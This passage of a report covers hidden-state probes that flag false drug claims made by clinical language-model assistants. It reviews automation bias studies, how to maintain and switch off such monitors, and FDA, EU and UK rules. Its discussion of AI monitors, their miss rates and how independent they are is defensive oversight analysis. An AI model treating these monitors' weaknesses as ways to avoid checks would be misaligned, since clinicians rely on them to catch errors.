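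Even then, clinicians who could see the alerts initially ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. Penda responded with coaching, local champions and personal feedback, and their rate fell to about 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. During that period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

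Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested nearly the same tool without added incentives in a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not significant. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so they must have objected to many of the partial responses too.

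Clinicians will probably be less receptive to a monitor whose flags are right 11% of the time. A builder who wants clinicians to act on red flags should reserve them for claims that a look-up has confirmed as wrong and show unconfirmed suspicions less intrusively.

### When clinicians trust the AI too much

Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a system's output despite signs that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a mid-2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the errors did not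 affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

Wrong suggestions can mislead experienced readers too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built up trust before the errors began. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

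Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so the harm occurred in about 10% of the cases where it could have. The low overall rate mostly reflects how rarely that AI was wrong, and a hospital can't assume that a language model writing drug advice will be wrong as rarely.

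Adding an explanation to the advice may not help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### What a missing flag suggests

A monitor can make care less safe if clinicians treat unflagged claims as verified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of automated systems in settings such as aviation overlook problems the systems fail to flag.

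*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without it. The errors they missed ranged from significant to potentially lethal.

In the example, an unflagged claim deserves only slightly more trust than an unchecked one, because 98% of unflagged claims are true, compared with 97% of all claims. Suppose clinicians would spot 150 of the 300 false claims without a monitor. With the monitor, they stop 125 by acting on every correct flag. To reach 150 again, they must still spot 25 of the 175 false claims the monitor missed, or about one in seven. If they stop checking unflagged claims, they will catch 25 fewer false claims than they would have without the monitor.

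The display can affect whether clinicians take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Penda added a green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick saved time, but independent doctors found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits whose treatment check ended in green and 68.1% of those that ended in red. For diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whichever colour appeared. The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a neutral message such as "no flag raised; dose not checked" would be more accurate than a tick.

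### Keeping the monitor working

A model update can change the scores without any visible fault, so the hospital should treat each new version as untested. Changes to the prompt or the software that runs the model need the same care. Legal duties may apply as well, but the technical routine is similar either way:

1. Run the same labelled test claims through the new version and compare the old probe with a refitted one.
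2. Refit the calibration and reset the threshold.
3. Run the monitor silently on live text, as Penda did with its comparison group, and compare the number and type of flags with the previous version's.
4. Have a clinician review a sample of those flags before anyone else sees them.

Counting flags daily is an easy check between updates, and a sudden fall deserves as much attention as a sudden rise. Either change may have a cause outside the model. For example, *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about unverified home medicines that appeared because physicians had opened the task before pharmacists finished their part.

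Flag counts don't show how many errors were missed, so someone also has to check a sample of unflagged claims. Estimating a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 claims, or 100 a day for a month. In the example, that would narrow missed errors to between about 135 and 225 a day, and the share of errors caught to between about 36% and 48%. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged claims mixed together and unlabeled, because automation bias can affect them too.

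The hospital should report results for each specialty, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. Mishra's team found an AUROC of 0.86 in nephrology and 0.71 in rheumatology. Under the bell-curve assumption, a monitor that flags 10% of true claims would catch 60% of the false claims in nephrology but only 31% in rheumatology. Some specialties may need their own threshold, and others may be better off without the monitor.

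The hospital should agree on reasons to switch the monitor off before launch, while nobody has a stake in keeping it. One reason is that the share of flags that are correct is close to the overall error rate, since flagging claims at random would do as well. Another is a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which Ray and colleagues propose as a measure of fatigue. The hospital should also switch the monitor off if a text-only classifier or a direct look-up catches as many errors with fewer false alarms, and after any model update until the new version passes its tests.

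Clinicians need to know when the monitor is off. Otherwise, someone used to seeing flags could think a screen without them means the monitor found nothing wrong.

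## Meeting regulators' expectations for clinical decision support

The evidence a developer must provide for a drug assistant depends mostly on whether the assistant counts as a medical device. In the United States, the FDA does not have to review software outside that definition before clinicians use it. Adding a reliability score could change whether an assistant counts as a device. European law defines medical devices differently.

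### The four American criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
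3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The "signal" in the first criterion means something like an electrocardiogram, so reading a language model's hidden states does not violate that criterion. The criteria apply to each function separately, and one product can combine device and non-device functions.

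The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. It isn't binding, but it is the best available indication of which products the agency will pursue.

### What changed in January 2026

The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 version, giving a single recommendation made the software a device. The FDA still considers a specific treatment output to fail the third criterion, but it now intends not to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests a particular approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

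The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", which goes further than the FDA's own text. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the criterion and that the agency could stop tolerating it. Another firm, Covington, notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Insomnia has several reasonable treatments, so an assistant that answers only "zolpidem" would have a weak claim to the exception.

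The FDA also dropped its 2022 position that a risk score for a disease always fails the third criterion. It now tolerates software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events, but not software that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA gives no example of a score like a probe's, which is about a claim rather than a patient.

Urgent decisions remain a problem. The agency moved most of its discussion of them from the third criterion to the fourth, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. In the March webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed that urgency still counts under the fourth criterion.

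Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation. Yet the guidance barely mentions AI, except as one example of a method that developers should summarise for users. It leaves open how a medical chatbot could meet the criteria.

### A drug-information assistant for clinicians

Suppose a doctor asks an assistant for the starting dose of zolpidem for a woman, and it answers "5 mg" and shows the relevant passage from the current US label. The developer has a good case that this product falls outside the device rules. The FDA's examples of non-device software include recommendations that match a drug's current labelling, as well as alerts about interactions and allergies. The agency expects developers to keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the current version, for instance through a link to DailyMed,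 a public database of drug labels.

An assistant that answers from its weights alone would be harder to defend. The FDA interprets the second criterion as covering information that someone has independently verified, and under the fourth it wants clinicians to be able to identify the underlying sources. If an answer has no source, the doctor has nothing to review. The FDA has not applied the criteria to such a product, so this is an interpretation, but it follows closely from the text.

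Whether an assistant counts as a medical device also depends on what users ask it. In the FDA's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is not a device, but software that assesses whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is. The second function counts because it gives a specific directive for an urgent decision. Users could ask an open-ended assistant to do both, so its developer would have to restrict what it answers or accept that one of its functions is a device. Offering the assistant to patients would also make it a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for every patient-facing tool.

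### The same assistant with a reliability score

Suppose the developer adds a probe and displays its score beside each claim. The guidance doesn't discuss hidden states, so both readings below are interpretations.

On the favourable reading, the score helps the doctor review the recommendation. The FDA recommends that software show users "knowns/unknowns" that bear on a recommendation, such as missing or unexpected input data. A low score is arguably another such unknown, and it shows the doctor which claim most needs checking. The score doesn't recommend any treatment. The developer can also describe the probe, its training data and its results in validation studies in plain language. The FDA asks for this kind of disclosure even when an algorithm is proprietary.

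On the unfavourable reading, the score is based on information that no clinician can review. The FDA wants recommendations to rest on information the intended user can understand. A doctor can read a drug label but can't interpret 4,096 hidden-state values, and nobody can give the doctor a pharmacological reason why "10" scored 0.70. The doctor may then rely on the score instead of reading the source.

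The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for the fourth criterion. The clinical experiments described in the previous section support this concern, though Cooley objects that the agency itself cites only one paper for it, from a 2004 aeronautics conference.

The case that the score meets regulators' expectations is stronger when the score only prompts the doctor to check a source, and weaker when it replaces the source or determines what the doctor sees.

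| What the product does with the score | What the clinician can review | Likely position under the fourth criterion (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers a label look-up and shows the passage | The label | Easiest to defend |
| Shows the score beside the claim and its source | The source, plus a summary of how the probe performs | Arguable either way |
| Removes or reorders recommendations | The remaining recommendations, but not why others disappeared | Hard to defend, because the score helps determine the recommendation |
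| Shows the score instead of a source | Only the score | Probably fails |

A high reliability score cannot make up for an assistant's lack of sources. The score may be a reason to believe a claim, but it isn't the basis for the assistant's recommendation.

The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their product meets the fourth criterion. A useful test of this product would assign low scores to some correct claims and high scores to some false ones, and make the label available in every case. If doctors mostly follow the score when it conflicts with the label, that design does not meet the criterion.

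### What the FDA asks of a device

A product that counts as a medical device needs FDA authorisation unless the FDA exempts it or chooses not to enforce the requirement. Depending on the product's risk and whether a similar device is already on the market, the developer may have to show that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device (a 510(k) submission), ask the FDA to classify it as a new type of device (a De Novo request), or apply for full premarket approval.

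The fullest statement of what an AI submission should contain is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has been in draft since January 2025. It covers the description of the model and its data, validation, performance across patient groups, and monitoring after release. It also includes advice on usability evaluation and an example model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. In one of its lists of planned guidance, the FDA put the final version on its lower-priority B-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

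Existing quality rules are poorly suited to monitoring language models after release. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that design changes trigger verification after release, but a generative model's performance can drift without any discrete change. A drug assistant's performance could drift because doctors start asking about newly approved drugs. According to Mondaq, the FDA has asked the public how developers should detect and respond to changes in performance, so it hasn't settled on a method.

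Planned changes have clearer rules. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a developer can have future updates reviewed in advance. The plan describes each intended change, how it will be made and tested, and its likely effect on risk. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the developer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one. Other changes may still need a new submission.

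Refitting a probe suits such a plan because it is a narrow, repeatable procedure. The developer could specify the labelled claims, the kind of probe, the rule for choosing a layer and the tests that the new version must pass. For example, the plan might require the probe to catch at least 75% of false claims, measured at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and flag at most 12% of true ones, measured at the upper end. On a sealed test set of 400 false and 2,000 true claims, the refitted probe would then have to catch at least 316 false claims (79%) and flag no more than 212 true ones (10.6%). If it failed, the developer would have to keep the old model version or switch the monitor off, as the plan allowed.

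The plan should also limit how many versions of the probe the developer can test. A developer who keeps refitting the probe until a version passes will eventually select one that passes by luck. The test claims need updating because drug labels change, but the developer should write the rule for updating them before seeing any results.

If a new language model made the refit necessary, however, the assistant's answers have changed too, and the plan must cover both changes. A promise to adopt whatever model the vendor releases next would be too vague to test in advance. Changing the intended users from doctors to patients would also be a much larger change than a refit.

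### The FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for submissions. Comments closed on 19 October. The agency received more than 500, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and companies.

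Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposals in the FDA's discussion paper closely and in detail. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells regulatory services and has lobbied for some of the ideas, so its enthusiasm warrants some caution.

The paper would rate each function by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting without supervision, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on consequences and advice on adjusting a basal insulin dose ranks high, although both only provide information. A drug assistant could give both kinds of advice, so its developer would have to plan for the riskier one or exclude it. The FDA also considers that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, and by the same reasoning, neither would adding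 a reliability score.

Before release, the developer would test the product on up to ten elements. Several match problems covered in earlier sections:

- Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to a clinician, where false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure.
- Clinical knowledge, including contraindications, interactions and current guidelines.
- Dosing by weight or kidney function, including the detection of implausible values.
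- Consistency across repeated runs and paraphrased questions.

A probe could help with the first of these by prompting the assistant to express doubt or refer the question to a clinician. It would not help with outdated information that the model treats as true. Too many false alarms could also count against the product, because the FDA would consider excessive refusal a failure.

The FDA would test the final product as users receive it, not the underlying model alone, so a probe's AUROC would be supporting evidence at most. Where tests like these aren't enough, the agency suggests five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings: running the product on past patient data, running it silently alongside care, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge its output on real cases, and conducting a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing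 the product with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, but Lenz is more doubtful because the agency has long had a similar option for other devices and has been reluctant to use it. She adds that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority, and that the paper doesn't explain how developers should derive their acceptance criteria.

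One question in the paper is whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. A probe might qualify, although the term more naturally describes a separate AI system. The FDA also wants anyone who judges test results to be independent of the product's developer and the model's developer, even if the judge is a language model. A probe that reads the model it is meant to check would have difficulty meeting that standard, so its scores should not serve as test labels.

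The paper also covers updates by the underlying model's supplier. Suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA about a model's architecture, training data, known failures and update commitments. The developer of a monitor specifically needs advance notice of updates, continued access to the old version during testing, and access to hidden states. The developer can secure all three by contract without waiting for the FDA.

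Formal guidance may not come soon. Covington (2026) notes that the FDA authorised its first change control plans in about 2020, years before it had formal guidance on them, and may also develop its generative AI policy through individual decisions. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a possible precedent. However, it describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed clinical protocol, so the clearance gives little indication of how the FDA would treat an assistant that generates its own drug advice. Congress could also act. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a senator has released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI.

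### Transparency rules for US health records

Separate federal rules cover decision support inside electronic health records. They apply to developers of certified record systems, not directly to hospitals, and can apply whether or not the FDA considers the software a device.

Under a rule known as HTI-1, these developers had to meet new transparency requirements from January 2025. They must let users see 31 facts about the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, training data, known risks, validation results and update schedule. The rule's broad definition of a predictive tool covers models that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A probe that classifies claims would probably fit this definition if it supported clinical decisions.

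In December 2025, the federal health IT office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. Developers will need to check whether the proposal was finalized before relying on either the current or the proposed rules. Even if the requirements are removed, a hospital can ask for the same information in its contract. It would need most of that information to judge whether a probe's test results apply to its own patients and notes.

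### The European Union

European law classifies software by its medical purpose and has no general exception for recommendations that a clinician can review. A searchable drug reference is usually not a device. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving Philips France, that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The court applied an older directive, but the current Medical Device Regulation defines devices at least as broadly. An interaction alert that is not regulated as a device in the United States can therefore be regulated as one in France.

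Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation sets the software's risk class. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Since a wrong dose of some drugs can kill, class IIa might be hard to justify for a general drug assistant. All three classes require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that EU governments authorise to inspect devices. Software that influences the use of a device takes that device's class. This rule would probably apply to an activation monitor sold separately from the assistant.

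A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients may qualify for an exemption. Among other conditions, it must show that no equivalent device on the market meets those patients' needs, and it can't pass the tool to another legal entity.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI devices that need a notified body. Three of them bear directly on a monitor:

- **Accuracy (Article 15).** The system must be appropriately accurate for its purpose, and its instructions must state the accuracy levels and how the developer measured them. For a monitor, the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate would be more informative than AUROC.
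- **Logging (Article 12).** The system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation. A useful record would include each claim's score, the threshold, the versions of the model and probe, and the clinician's response.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it, and must remain aware of automation bias.

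The article on oversight comes closest to addressing probes because it mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available", but it doesn't require any particular tool. A probe's score could make oversight worse if clinicians misunderstand it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some AI systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage. The 2028 date applies to AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, including medical devices. A drug assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore has until August 2028, but the medical device rules already apply to it.

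Those rules may change as well. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation, including Rule 11. The proposal would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, so that most of the high-risk duties would reach developers through device law instead of applying directly. It has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so developers should plan for the current rules and follow its progress.

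The AI Act treats some planned changes much as the FDA does. If a provider documents a change at the first assessment, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and doesn't require a new assessment. However, this provision is for systems that continue to learn after release. It's unclear whether it also covers a probe that staff refit by hand, so the developer should ask the notified body before the first update.

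### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. Under the British rules, some decision support software falls into the lowest class, so its manufacturer can declare compliance without outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long planned to raise the class of some of this software. Since June 2025, it has required closer monitoring of devices after release.

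The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme for testing regulatory approaches on real AI devices, and a national commission is advising on new rules for AI in healthcare. The framework for regulating generative AI is unfinished. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American regulators discussing their work on it at an October 2026 conference in Boston.

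In England, NHS safety standards apply alongside device law. The supplier must keep a log of hazards and the measures that control them, and the hospital must do the same for its own use of the product. A supplier that lists a probe as the control for wrong drug doses needs evidence that the probe catches them. If it catches only 42% of false claims, as in the previous section's example, most of the hazard remains and needs another control.

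### What a developer relying on a probe would have to show

None of these American, European or British rules requires developers to monitor a model's internal states. The nearest requirements concern uncertainty, performance and human oversight, which developers can address in other ways. RAPS reported that when the FDA's advisory committee discussed generative AI in 2024, its members wanted submissions to include uncertainty estimates for the data and the model. A probe could provide such estimates, but so could repeated sampling or the model's own stated probability.

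A regulator would have reason to treat a probe like any other safety measure and require evidence that supports what the developer claims for it.

| Claim about the probe | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It finds false drug claims | The share caught and the share of true claims flagged, at the chosen threshold, on the product's own errors, with results for each specialty |
| It adds to simpler methods | A comparison with a label look-up, a text-only classifier and the model's stated probability on the same claims |
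| It makes decisions safer | Clinicians' final decisions with and without the monitor |
| Clinicians understand it | Usability tests that include misleading scores and false claims with no flag |
| It keeps working after updates | A prespecified refit, a sealed test set, and a rule for switching the monitor off |

Evidence about clinicians' decisions is the hardest to collect. Suppose clinicians without the monitor act on 50% of the false claims they see, and the developer hopes the monitor will reduce this to 40%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level requires about 385 false claims in each group, and more if each clinician judges several. If 3% of claims in ordinary use are false, each group would need to see nearly 13,000 claims to encounter that many, and experts would have to check them all.

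Planting false claims in simulated cases allows a much smaller study. It also makes errors far more common than in practice, so clinicians may stay more alert than they would on a ward. A silent run on live questions can measure the real error rate and the number of flags, but not how clinicians respond to them. A developer would need both studies, as well as monitoring of actual decisions after release.

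Whether the probe belongs in the submission may depend on how it compares with a label look-up. A reviewer can see the exact line a look-up relied on, and the look-up needs no refitting when the language model changes. The developer would have to show that the probe catches enough errors the look-up misses, such as unsupported statements in a discharge summary, to justify the extra testing.
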